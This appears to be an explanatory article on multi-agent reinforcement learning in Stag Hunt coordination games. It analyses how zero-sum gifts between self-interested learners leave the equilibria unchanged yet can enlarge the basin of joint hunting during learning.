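# Zero-sum gifts and side payments between self-interested learners in coordination games

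## Coordination games and why independent learners settle for the safe outcome

A coordination game has several stable outcomes, each of which the players reach by matching their actions. Drivers choosing a side of the road play such a game, because they can all keep left or all keep right but can't mix the two. In some coordination games, everyone would do best by matching on one particular action, but anyone who takes that action alone does badly. Players who are unsure what the others will do often end up matching on a safer action that leaves them all worse off than the best match would.

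The same thing happens in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own numerical reward. Some researchers have proposed letting the agents give reward to one another, as a gift, as payment for a particular action, or as a fixed share of what they earn. Such a transfer is zero-sum if the giver loses exactly what the others gain. A zero-sum transfer leaves the total reward unchanged, so it is far from obvious that it should change what the agents learn to do.

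### The Stag Hunt

The standard example comes from a story in Rousseau, which Skyrms (2001) quotes in *The Stag Hunt*. In the story, every man hunting a deer knew that he had to keep to his post, but any of them would have left it for a passing hare. Skyrms points out that the story leaves much open, including the value of a hare and of a share of the deer. Game theorists supply these values. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, use the payoffs below, with mushrooms in place of the hare.

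| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, r | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the partner's. The two players choose simultaneously. A player who forages gets 1 whatever the partner does. A player who hunts gets 2 if the partner also hunts, and otherwise gets r, the risk parameter. Wang and colleagues set r to −2, −6 and −10, and call these the low-, medium- and high-risk games.

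A pure equilibrium is a pair of actions, chosen without randomising, from which neither player gains by switching alone. One can find the pure equilibria by checking best replies, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) does for several small games in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* If the partner hunts, the row player gets 2 from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts. If the partner forages, the row player gets r from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it forages, since r is negative. The game is symmetric, so the partner's best replies are the same. Both hunting and both foraging are therefore equilibria. The two mismatched cells are not, because in each of them a player would gain by switching.

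An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if no player would earn more at any other equilibrium and at least one would earn less. Joint hunting is payoff-dominant here. It is also the prosocial equilibrium, the one with the largest total payoff, since the players earn a total of 4 by hunting together and 2 by foraging together.

Risk dominance identifies the equilibrium a player should lean towards when unsure what the other will do. The simplest test, which *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* uses, assumes that the partner is equally likely to take either action. Hunting then yields (2 + r)/2 on average and foraging yields 1, so foraging is better whenever r is below zero. In the medium-risk game, hunting averages −2. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the idea, compare equilibria by multiplying together what each player would lose by deviating alone. At joint hunting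 a deviator loses 1, so the product is 1. At joint foraging a deviator loses 1 − r, so the product is (1 − r)², which is 9, 49 and 121 in the three games. The equilibrium with the higher product is risk-dominant. Both tests select joint foraging in all three games.

Neither player receives r at either equilibrium, so lowering it from −2 to −10 would not change the payoffs of two players who already hunt together. It would make a mismatch worse for the player who hunts, so each player would need to be more confident that the other will hunt before hunting makes sense.

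### Four other games

Some related games have payoffs that look much like the Stag Hunt's but behave quite differently. The table lists the payoffs for each combination of actions, again with the row player's payoff first. Action 1 is Hunt in the Stag Hunt and Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Game | Both take 1 | Row 1, partner 2 | Row 2, partner 1 | Both take 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
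| Bach or Stravinsky | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Assurance | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 2, 2 | r, 1 | 1, r | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Pure Coordination, the players only need to match, and neither equilibrium is better. In Bach or Stravinsky, they would rather attend the same concert than different ones but disagree about the composer. Their combined payoff is 3 whichever concert they attend together. Any equilibrium the learners reach in these two games is prosocial, so a transfer cannot improve the outcome in that respect.

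Assurance has a better and a worse equilibrium, with the same payoffs of 2 and 1 as the Stag Hunt. But both players get nothing if their actions don't match, so the second action gives no more protection against a mismatch than the first. A player should take the first action as long as the partner does so more than a third of the time. The best equilibrium is therefore also the risk-dominant one.

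In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a coordination game, defecting yields 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 0. Defecting is therefore better in both cases, and joint defection is the only equilibrium. If both agents cooperate, either could gain 2 by switching alone. This difference from the Stag Hunt matters for what transfers might do, because two agents who forage need only a way to reach a better equilibrium that already exists, whereas two agents who defect have no better equilibrium to reach unless someone changes the incentives.

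### The hunting threshold

How likely must the partner be to hunt before hunting is worth it? Call that probability p. Hunting pays 2 with probability p and r otherwise; foraging pays 1. Hunting is at least as good when

2p + r(1 − p) ≥ 1, that is, when p ≥ (1 − r)/(2 − r).

The right-hand side is the hunting threshold, written p\* below. It equals 3/4 in the low-risk game, 7/8 in the medium-risk game and 11/12 in the high-risk game. Odds make the reason plain. A hunter stands to gain 1 over foraging if the partner turns up and to lose 1 − r if not, so the odds of the partner turning up must be at least 1 − r to one: three to one, seven to one, eleven to one. At r = 0 the threshold would be exactly one half, and a threshold above one half is just another way of writing that foraging is risk-dominant. (A footnote in the paper by Peysakhovich and Lerer discussed next has the two labels the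 wrong way round.)

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use the threshold to explain where learning ends up. In their model, two players play the game repeatedly. Each estimates how likely the other is to hunt, plays the best reply to that estimate, and then raises it if the other hunted or lowers it if the other foraged. Past rounds affect play only through these estimates, so the players do not use strategies such as "I hunt if you hunted last time".

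If both players start with beliefs above p\*, both hunt, and seeing the other hunt makes each more confident, so they keep hunting for good. If both start below p\*, both forage, and each becomes less confident that the other will hunt, so they keep foraging. The set of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction. If one player starts above p\* and the other below, the first hunts alone. The hunter then becomes less confident and the forager more confident, and the result depends on whose belief crosses p\* first.

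If the two starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of starting points in each region is simple to work out.

| Game | Threshold p\* | Both start above | Both start below | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (r = −2) | 3/4 | 6.3% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Medium risk (r = −6) | 7/8 | 1.6% | 76.6% | 21.9% |
| High risk (r = −10) | 11/12 | 0.7% | 84.0% | 15.3% |

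So joint hunting is perfectly stable, and almost nobody starts where it is certain to be reached. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise and hunt with probability exactly p\*. It is unstable: a slight push sends both players away from it, so learning does not come to rest there.)

Learners need not hold explicit beliefs for the threshold to govern them. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, analyse agents that adjust their own probability of hunting in whichever direction raises their expected reward. Let one agent hunt with probability p and its partner with probability q. The first agent's expected reward is

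p[2q + r(1 − q)] + (1 − p),

and its slope with respect to p is (2 − r)(q − p\*). The agent hunts more if its partner is above the threshold and less if its partner is below. When both start below, both slide towards foraging. Tang and colleagues conclude that from uniformly random starting points the chance of ending at joint hunting is at most 1 − p\*², which comes to 44%, 23% and 16% in the three games.

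That upper bound is loose because it counts every split start as a success. In this simple model, if both agents learn at the same small rate, the sum p + q moves away from 2p\* while the difference between p and q shrinks, so the pair ends up hunting only if p + q starts above 2p\*. Those starting points form a triangle of area 2/(2 − r)² in one corner of the square of possible starts. The chance of reaching joint hunting is therefore 12.5% in the low-risk game, 3.1% in the medium-risk game and 1.4% in the high-risk game.

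Experiments with other payoffs are consistent with this, though their figures do not apply to these three games. Tang and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning method, on Stag Hunts with thresholds from 6/7 to 101/102, running each ten times. The agents rarely reached joint hunting, and reached it less often as the loss from hunting alone grew. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) mapped a basin directly by starting ordinary learners from 441 evenly spaced points in their own Stag Hunt, and 27% of the points led to cooperation.

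A Stag Hunt is hard for learners when its threshold is high, but they can succeed when it is lower. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5 for hunting together, 2 for catching hares together, 3 for catching a hare while the partner hunts, and 0 for hunting alone. The threshold in that game is exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Three of the learning methods the paper compares reached joint hunting in all 30 of their runs, while the others did not reach it consistently.

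### Two independent learners

An independent learner improves its own reward by trial and error and treats the other agents as part of its environment. The approach is popular because any method for training a single agent then works unchanged. As Garrido-Merchán explains, it assumes that the other agents' behaviour is fixed, which is false when they are learning too. If a partner forages because its earlier attempts to hunt together failed, an independent learner learns only that hunting brings little reward. It does not take into account that its own hunting might have led the partner to hunt again.

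Two such learners matter for the study of transfers. The first is softmax policy gradient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here a probability for each one. The agent keeps a score x for every action and chooses action j with probability

exp(x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_k),

so that raising one score makes that action likelier and all the others less likely. Only the differences between scores count. After each batch of play the agent nudges its scores in the direction that most increases its expected reward; that direction is the gradient. In a game this small the gradient can be computed exactly from the payoff table, and Wang and colleagues do so, which lets them follow the learning as a smooth path from any starting point. With only Hunt and Forage available, the path obeys the rule already derived: an agent's probability of hunting rises when the partner is above p\* and falls when it is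 below. The softmax affects speed. An agent that is nearly certain of its action changes its mind very slowly, so the boundary between the basins bends, but two agents who both start below the threshold still end up foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained softmax agents on this very payoff table with a range of values for r, and selfish pairs coordinated poorly.

The second learner, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), estimates the reward each action will bring (the action's Q-value) and takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than adjusting probabilities. It makes these estimates with a neural network trained on a store of past rounds. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never learn more about the actions it had rated poorly, so DQN explores by picking an action at random with probability ε. Wang and colleagues start ε at 0.3 and reduce it exponentially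 to 0.01 over 20,000 steps.

Exploration is how a DQN agent learns, and in a Stag Hunt it is also what its partner has to fear. Take the medium-risk game at the start of training, and give the learner the best partner it could hope for, one whose estimates already favour hunting. That partner hunts on purpose 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time it acts at random, which means hunting half the time. It hunts in 85% of rounds altogether. The threshold is 87.5%. Hunting against this partner pays

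0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × (−6) = 0.8,

and foraging pays 1. The best reply to a willing hunter is to forage. Nor is the learner making a mistake that better information would cure: an agent who knew the payoff table by heart, and knew exactly how its partner behaved, would forage too.

The same partner would be worth hunting with in the low-risk game, where hunting yields 1.4 on average, but not in the high-risk game, where it yields 0.2. A willing hunter who explores with probability ε hunts with probability 1 − ε/2, so hunting is the best reply only while ε is at most 2/(2 − r). That limit is 1/2 in the low-risk game, 1/4 in the medium-risk game and 1/6 in the high-risk game. By the end of training, ε is 0.01, well below all three limits, and a willing hunter hunts 99.5% of the time. Two agents who had learnt to hunt together would therefore continue. But mismatches are most common early in training,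 and by the time exploration has faded each agent may well have learnt to forage. In the medium-risk game, hunting with a partner who prefers foraging and explores 30% of the time yields −4.8 on average, so an agent needs few samples to learn to avoid it.

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this trap the alter-exploration problem and measures how often at least one of n agents is exploring, which is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With two agents at ε = 0.3, at least one acts at random in about 51% of the early rounds. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trap in a three-action game where the best action, A, is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it at least 2/5 of the time. Two agents that start by picking uniformly at random choose A a third of the time, and both drift away from it.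 This threshold is far lower than in any of the three Stag Hunts, but the agents still miss it because their initial choices are spread over three actions.

There is some evidence that the damage outlasts the exploration. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents that explored more during training cooperated less afterwards, even with exploration switched off, and that this held over 30 random seeds. The result is suggestive at most, because the agents shared a single policy instead of learning independently, and they faced a temptation to defect, which the Stag Hunt lacks.

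Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, model a population in which successful strategies spread but the noise never fades, because individuals still occasionally switch at random. In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria (ones where a player who switches alone always does worse), the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run. Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example. The payoff is 4 for hunting together, 3 for catching a hare and 1 for hunting alone, which gives a threshold of 2/3, lower than in any of the three games above. One agent at a time reconsiders its action and usually picks the better one. When mistakes are common, the pair spends 26% of its time hunting together and 43% with both after hares. As mistakes become rarer, these figures move to 11.5% and 85%, and then to 0.005% and 99.995%. Garrido-Merchán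 concludes that neither more data nor a larger network will close the gap.

That conclusion applies to learners that keep making mistakes forever and have unlimited time. In a finite training run, a DQN agent whose exploration shrinks to 1% can stay at whichever outcome it settles on, and that depends a good deal on where it starts. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) claims only that, for a related family of learners, the risk-dominant outcome may prevail with positive probability, because an agent loses payoff when its partner deviates. This weaker claim is encouraging for transfers, because they could influence the outcome if it depends on the starting point and on what happens early in learning.

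Most known remedies give up part of the set-up. Shcherbinin and colleagues enlarged the cooperative basin from 27% to 42.6% by having each agent work out how its behaviour would alter its partner's later learning, so that it no longer treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Tang and colleagues train agents on many randomly altered payoff tables and keep the best result, which requires someone able to alter payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer include partners' rewards in each agent's objective, but Wang and colleagues object that this assumes an authority able to dictate the agents' objectives.

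Allowing transfers requires fewer changes. The agents remain self-interested and learn independently, and the payoffs for hunting and foraging stay the same, but the agents can now give reward to one another. The question is whether transfers that only redistribute reward can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

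## What a zero-sum gift is, and why it leaves the equilibria unchanged

The simplest transfer is an unconditional gift, which the recipient gets whatever it does in that round. Wang and colleagues add such gifts to a game by letting each player choose, alongside its game action, whether to give away a fixed amount, the gift value γ, or nothing. All players make both choices at the same time, so nobody sees a gift before acting. The other players split each gift equally.

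Suppose there are N players. Write u_i(a) for what the original game pays player i when the players take the actions a, and g_i for player i's gift, which is either 0 or γ. Player i's reward in the gifting game is

u_i(a) − g_i + (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} g_j.

Each gift is split equally among the other N − 1 players, so together they gain what the giver loses. For example, with three players and γ = 10, if only one player gives, that player loses 10 and the other two get 5 each. The total reward is therefore still the sum of the u_i(a), as it was without gifts.

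In the two-player Stag Hunt, each player now has four actions, because it can hunt or forage and can do either with or without a gift. Wang and colleagues set γ to 10, which produces these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Hunt | Forage | Hunt + gift | Forage + gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | r, 1 | 12, −8 | r + 10, −9 |
| **Forage** | 1, r | 1, 1 | 11, r − 10 | 11, −9 |
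| **Hunt + gift** | −8, 12 | r − 10, 11 | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| **Forage + gift** | −9, r + 10 | −9, 11 | 1, r | 1, 1 |

The bottom-right quarter of the table is the same as the top-left, because two gifts of 10 cancel out. In the top-right quarter, a gift from the foraging partner raises a player's payoff for hunting alone in the medium-risk game from −6 to 4. This doesn't insure the player against hunting alone, because it would have received the same gift if it had foraged, and would then have had 11. Hunting alone still leaves it 7 worse off than foraging, as it would without the gift.

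### Why nobody gives at equilibrium

One action strictly dominates another if it yields a higher reward whatever the other players do. Keeping the gift strictly dominates giving it. If the other players' actions and gifts are fixed, and so is player i's own game action, then the payoff u_i(a) is the same whether or not i gives, because it depends only on the game actions. The gifts that i receives are also the same, because they depend only on the other players. Only the term −g_i differs, so player i gets exactly γ more by giving nothing.

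The table shows this. In every column, the row player gets 10 less from hunting with a gift than from hunting without one: −8 instead of 2, r − 10 instead of r, 2 instead of 12, and r instead of r + 10. The same holds for foraging. The argument works for any number of players, any underlying game and any positive gift γ.

Wang and colleagues use this to show that the pure equilibria of the gifting game are the pure equilibria of the original game, with no gifts. The proof has two directions:

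- Take any pure equilibrium of the gifting game. Nobody gives, since a giver could gain γ by stopping. With no gifts, the payoffs are those of the original game, and no player can gain by switching its game action. So the game actions form an equilibrium of the original game.
- Take any pure equilibrium of the original game, and let nobody give. A player who switches its game action gains nothing, because the original game already rules that out. A player who also starts giving does worse still, by γ.

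The gifting Stag Hunt therefore has two pure equilibria, joint hunting and joint foraging, both without gifts. If both players hunt and both give, each still gets 2, but either could get 12 by withholding its gift of 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint defection without gifts remains the only equilibrium, so an unconditional gift can't make cooperation stable in a single round.

The same holds for mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. Keeping the gift raises a player's payoff by γ whatever the partner does, so it raises the expected payoff by γ too. A player who gave with probability λ would therefore gain λγ by stopping. The Stag Hunt's unstable mixed equilibrium is unchanged, with no gifts.

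The hunting threshold does not change either. Suppose the partner hunts with probability q and gives with probability h. Hunting without giving then has an expected payoff of 2q + r(1 − q) + γh, and foraging without giving has one of 1 + γh. The γh terms cancel, so hunting is the better choice only if q is above the same p\* as before, however generous the partner is.

### Gifts on the way to equilibrium

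If gifts affect the outcome of a one-shot game, they must do so while the agents are still learning. An agent that always played its exact best reply would never give a gift, but a learner doesn't know at first that giving lowers its own payoff.

How long learners keep giving gifts depends on the learning rule. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, study learners that keep a running total of the payoff each action would have earned and favour the actions with high totals. They prove that such learners eventually abandon every strictly dominated action. In one version, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total. The total for an action with a gift falls behind the total for the same action without the gift by γ per unit of time, so the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's shrinks as exp(−γt).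 With γ = 10, the ratio falls below 1% of its starting value in half a unit of time.

The two learners described earlier work differently, so this theorem does not cover them directly. Softmax policy gradient changes an action's score more slowly when the agent rarely takes that action. A DQN agent keeps exploring, and two of its four actions include a gift, so it gives in at least ε/2 of the rounds even if it has learnt that giving doesn't increase its reward. That minimum is 15% at the start of Wang and colleagues' schedule and 0.5% at the end.

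Once the agents have settled on an equilibrium, the designer can take the gifting actions away. By then the agents use them only by accident, and their game actions are already an equilibrium of the game without gifts. Wang and colleagues therefore treat gifting as an addition for training. Being removable is an advantage over payments that make an otherwise unstable outcome stable. Agents who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma only because they are paid would have reason to defect once the payments stopped.

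### Why repeated play is different

The dominance argument assumes that a gift has no effect on what the other players do. This is always true in a single round with simultaneous choices. But if the same players meet again and remember what happened, a player can make its later actions depend on the gifts it received.

Suppose two players play the Stag Hunt for T rounds, and each player's payoff is the sum of its rewards. They plan to hunt in every round and to exchange gifts of 10 in the first. If either player fails to give, both will forage in every later round. This threat is credible because joint foraging is an equilibrium. A player that withholds its gift keeps 10 in the first round but loses 1 in each of the T − 1 later rounds, since it gets 1 from joint foraging instead of 2 from joint hunting.

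Over ten rounds, the threat reduces the player's payoff by only 9, so the player keeps its 10. A cleverer threat wouldn't work either. After the last gift in any plan, at most nine rounds remain, and in each of them the giver can get at most 2 for having given and can guarantee itself 1 by foraging, so no threat can take away more than 9. With eleven rounds, the player is indifferent between giving and keeping. With twelve or more, giving is strictly better, and the repeated game has an equilibrium with gifts that the one-shot game lacks.

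*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) explains that even a finite number of repetitions can enlarge the set of equilibria if the one-shot game has several equilibria with different payoffs, because players can threaten to end on a worse one. The Stag Hunt has such equilibria. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players who know which round is last have no worse equilibrium to threaten each other with in that round, and cooperation unravels from the end.

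None of these extra equilibria has a larger total payoff than hunting together in every round without gifts. The same threat can also support an arrangement in which only one player has to give. An agent whose policy doesn't depend on earlier rounds can't carry out such a threat.

### Budgets, subsidies and rewritten rewards

Several other schemes change what agents receive, and some have similar names. They differ in whether they change the total reward and in who decides the payment.

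| Scheme | Total reward | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gift | Unchanged | Each agent |
| Gift from a fixed budget | Rises with every gift | Each agent, until its budget runs out |
| Gift from a replenished budget | Rises with every gift | Each agent, within what its earnings allow |
| Outsider's subsidy | Rises by whatever the outsider actually pays | The outsider |
| Rewritten rewards | Can change by any amount | The designer |

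*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) is the source of the three gifting rules. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent can give as often as it likes and loses the value of each gift. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent starts every episode (one complete run of the game) with an allowance B that it can only give away. A gift reduces this allowance but not the agent's reward. Under the replenishable-budget rule, the allowance starts at zero and grows by a fixed fraction of the reward the agent collects from the environment. Gifts from other agents do not add to it, so agents cannot create extra reward by passing the same reward back and forth.

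The dominance argument fails when gifts come from a budget, because giving no longer lowers the giver's payoff. Take a one-shot Stag Hunt in which each player has a budget for one gift of 10 and unspent budget is worthless. Each player is indifferent between giving and not giving, so each of the two original pure equilibria becomes four, one for every combination of gifts. Two players who forage and give get 11 each, while two who hunt without giving get only 2 each. Lupu and Precup warn that frequent gifts from a large budget could draw agents away from earning reward in the environment. Even so, gifting almost disappeared under all three rules in their experiments, where giving took the place of another action and so used up a turn even when the gift came from a budget.

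Both kinds of rule remain in use. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compares zero-sum gifts with fixed-budget gifts and makes giving a separate yes-or-no choice, so an agent can act and give in the same step. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses "zero-sum gifting" differently, to mean handing over fractions of one's reward. This also leaves the total reward unchanged, but the amount given depends on what the giver earns, so it is reward sharing rather than a fixed gift.

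An outsider's subsidy, unlike a zero-sum gift, brings in money from someone who is not playing. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) also distinguishes external payments from internal transfers, which are budget-balanced (they sum to zero across the players). Its own transfers are conditional on what the recipient does. In *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), the outsider can't change the rules or take anything from the players, but can promise them payments that depend on everyone's actions.

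In the medium-risk Stag Hunt, an outsider could promise 7 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting would then give a player 2 if the partner hunts and 1 if not, while foraging always gives 1. Hunting is never worse than foraging and sometimes better, so both players hunt. Since neither hunts alone, the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outsider can bring about an outcome at zero cost in this way exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium. Joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, and by their formula it would cost 4 per round, since each player has to receive the 2 that it could gain by defecting. The promise in the Stag Hunt is smaller than Wang and colleagues' gift of 10, yet it removes the risk of hunting alone, because a player gets the money only if it hunts.

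Learners are more expensive to steer than players who reason their way to an equilibrium. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) consider an outsider who pays agents while they learn. The only assumption about the agents is that each eventually does about as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. They prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer the agents over arbitrarily long runs. However, the total can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

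A designer who can rewrite the rewards needs no payments between agents. Raising r from −6 to 1.5 would make hunting the better action whatever the partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer's approach also changes the rewards, by adding the partner's reward to each agent's own. The agents have no say in either change. With zero-sum gifts, the designer adds only the option to give, but it is less clear how much the agents decide early in training. Lupu and Precup point out that random exploration effectively forces agents to give at times, so many of the first gifts are accidental.

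## How an unconditional gift can change where learning ends

Any lasting effect of gifts must come from early in learning, when the agents still give often. Wang and colleagues examine that period with the softmax policy gradient learner.

### The gradient model

With gifting, each agent keeps a score x_j for each of four actions: Hunt, Forage, Hunt + gift and Forage + gift. The two agents have eight scores in total, so the state of learning is a point in an eight-dimensional space. Because the gradient is exact, the starting point alone determines where learning ends.

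Write π_j for the probability of action j, U_j for its expected payoff against the partner's current policy, and Ū for the agent's average payoff over its own four actions. The gradient rule is then

rate of change of x_j = π_j (U_j − Ū).

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) derives the same rule for softmax learners in general. An action's score rises if its payoff is above the agent's average and falls if it is below. The scores of rarely used actions change slowly because of the factor π_j.

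In the medium-risk game with γ = 10, Wang and colleagues find that adding the gifting actions leaves the equilibria unchanged but enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting, so more starting points lead there. They also vary the gift from 1 to 20 in the low-, medium- and high-risk games. They show the basins in plots, without percentages, and conclude that gifting makes risky coordination games more likely to end at the prosocial equilibrium.

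Their explanation, that gifts reduce the recipient's risk, doesn't fit their equations. They argue that an agent that hunts alone loses a lot, and a gift from its partner makes up some of the loss, so hunting becomes less dangerous to try.

### Gifts received cancel out

As in the calculation of the hunting threshold, a partner that gives with probability h adds γh to the payoff of every action, and so to the average Ū. The rule above uses only the difference U_j − Ū, so the two γh terms cancel and the partner's giving never affects how the agent's scores change during learning. Hennes and colleagues note more generally that adding the same amount to all of a softmax learner's payoffs does not change its policy when the gradient is exact.

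If the gifts were destroyed instead of delivered, an agent that chose to give would still lose γ, and every U_j − Ū would be the same as with real gifts. Both agents would therefore follow exactly the same path from every starting point, and joint hunting would have the same basin. So the larger basin in this model can't come from anything the gifts do for the agents who receive them.

The gift cancels out only if it is unconditional. *Cooperation and Coordination in Heterogeneous Populations with Interaction Diversity* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models a zero-sum gift that a strong player makes to a weak one only when both cooperate. That gift makes cooperating more attractive to the recipient than defecting.

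It also depends on the agents caring only about expected reward. Some learners also care about the spread of their rewards. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) builds such attitudes into the learning rule and finds that risk-seeking learners tend towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while risk-averse ones tend towards the action with the best worst case. For a risk-averse agent, the explanation in terms of risk could be partly right. If the partner gives mostly when it forages, the gifts arrive in the rounds when hunting goes badly, which is when a risk-averse agent values money most. If the partner gives equally often whether it hunts or forages, there is no such benefit. Wang and colleagues' softmax agents are risk-neutral, so they don't respond to this benefit even when it exists.

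### Gifts given favour the action already ahead

An agent that gives with probability λ lowers its own average payoff Ū by γλ. Hunting and foraging without a gift both do better relative to this lower average, so both scores get an extra push upwards. The rule multiplies each push by the probability of the action, so the action that the agent already takes more often gets the larger push.

To put this in a formula, let a be the probability of Hunt without a gift, b the probability of Forage without a gift, and p the total probability of hunting, with or without one. Let d be the expected advantage of hunting over foraging, which is (2 − r)(q − p\*) if the partner hunts with probability q. Hunt without a gift pays (1 − p)d + γλ more than the agent's average, and Forage without a gift pays −pd + γλ more. Multiplying the first by a and the second by b, and subtracting, gives the rate at which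 the score for Hunt gains on the score for Forage:

d[a(1 − p) + bp] + γλ(a − b).

The difference between two softmax scores is the log-odds of the two actions, so this is also the rate at which the log-odds of Hunt over Forage change. The first term is the ordinary incentive, which is negative whenever the partner is below the hunting threshold. The second term comes entirely from the cost of giving and does not contain the risk parameter r. It is positive if the agent hunts more than it forages and negative if it forages more.

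The figures that follow are a new calculation from these equations and do not appear in Wang and colleagues' paper. Take two identical agents in the medium-risk game with γ = 10. Each starts with a score of 1 for Hunt and 0 for the other three actions, so it hunts without a gift 47.5% of the time and takes each of the other actions 17.5% of the time. Altogether it hunts 65% of the time and gives 35% of the time. The threshold is 87.5%, so hunting is a bad bet, and d is −1.80. The ordinary incentive contributes

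−1.80 × (0.475 × 0.350 + 0.175 × 0.650) = −0.50,

and the cost of giving contributes

10 × 0.350 × (0.475 − 0.175) = 1.05.

The log-odds of Hunt over Forage therefore rise at a rate of about 0.55. If we group hunting with and without a gift together, and do the same for foraging, the log-odds rise at a rate of 0.72.

In the game without gifts, an agent with the same lead of 1 for Hunt hunts 73% of the time. Without the payoff lost to giving, the log-odds of hunting change at a rate of 2p(1 − p)d, which is −0.45. Hunting therefore becomes less likely, even though these agents start by hunting more often than the pair with gifts.

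Now suppose the agent starts out inclined to hunt and give, with a score of 1 for Hunt + gift and 0 for the other three actions. It still hunts 65% of the time, but the loss from giving now falls mostly on its most likely action. The log-odds of Hunt + gift over Forage + gift fall at a rate of 1.55, and those of Hunt over Forage without gifts fall at 0.31. A gift therefore strengthens an initial inclination to hunt only if the agent is inclined to hunt without giving.

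### From the first step to the end

A single learning step shows only which way the scores first move. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about one-step gradients in an appendix. A pair of learners could start moving towards hunting and then turn back once gifts became rare, because the push from giving shrinks as λ falls while the danger of hunting alone stays the same.

The table shows all three games from the first starting point, where Hunt without a gift has a lead of 1. The last column comes from applying the equations in small steps until the outcome was clear.

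| Game | First step, no gifts | First step, γ = 10 | Gift needed for a first step towards hunting | Where the pair ends with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (r = −2) | −0.03 | +0.94 | 1.1 | Both hunt |
| Medium risk (r = −6) | −0.45 | +0.55 | 4.8 | Both hunt |
| High risk (r = −10) | −0.88 | +0.16 | 8.5 | Both forage |

Without gifts, all three pairs end up foraging, because 73% is below the threshold in every game.

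In the medium-risk game with gifts, the probability of hunting rises from 65% to about 76% after 0.8 units of time and 84% after 2.4, and passes 87.5% after about 3.7. (In one unit of time, a score rising at a rate of 1 gains 1.) By then each agent gives in fewer than 3% of rounds, but the gifts are no longer needed because hunting has become the better choice.

The high-risk pair also starts by moving towards hunting, but after only 0.2 units of time the score for Hunt begins to fall relative to the score for Forage. The total probability of hunting peaks at about 68%, far below the 92% that the agents need, and then falls. In this case, the direction of the first step does not predict where learning ends. Doubling the gift to 20 is enough to take the same pair to joint hunting.

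### What a very large gift does

This suggests that the gift has to be large compared with the loss from hunting alone. The limiting case, in which it is enormous, has a neat solution. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* is the source of a useful change of variable. Instead of the score x_j, that 2026 paper tracks its reciprocal coordinate v_j = exp(−x_j), which shrinks towards zero as the score grows. The gradient rule becomes

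rate of change of v_j = −(U_j − Ū)/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(x_k) over all the actions. The probability π_j no longer appears as a separate factor.

When γ is very large, the payoff difference between hunting and foraging is negligible compared with what a giver loses. The two actions without a gift, Hunt and Forage, then exceed the average payoff by almost the same amount, so their reciprocal coordinates fall at the same speed and the distance between them stays fixed. The action that started ahead has the smaller coordinate and gets close to zero first.

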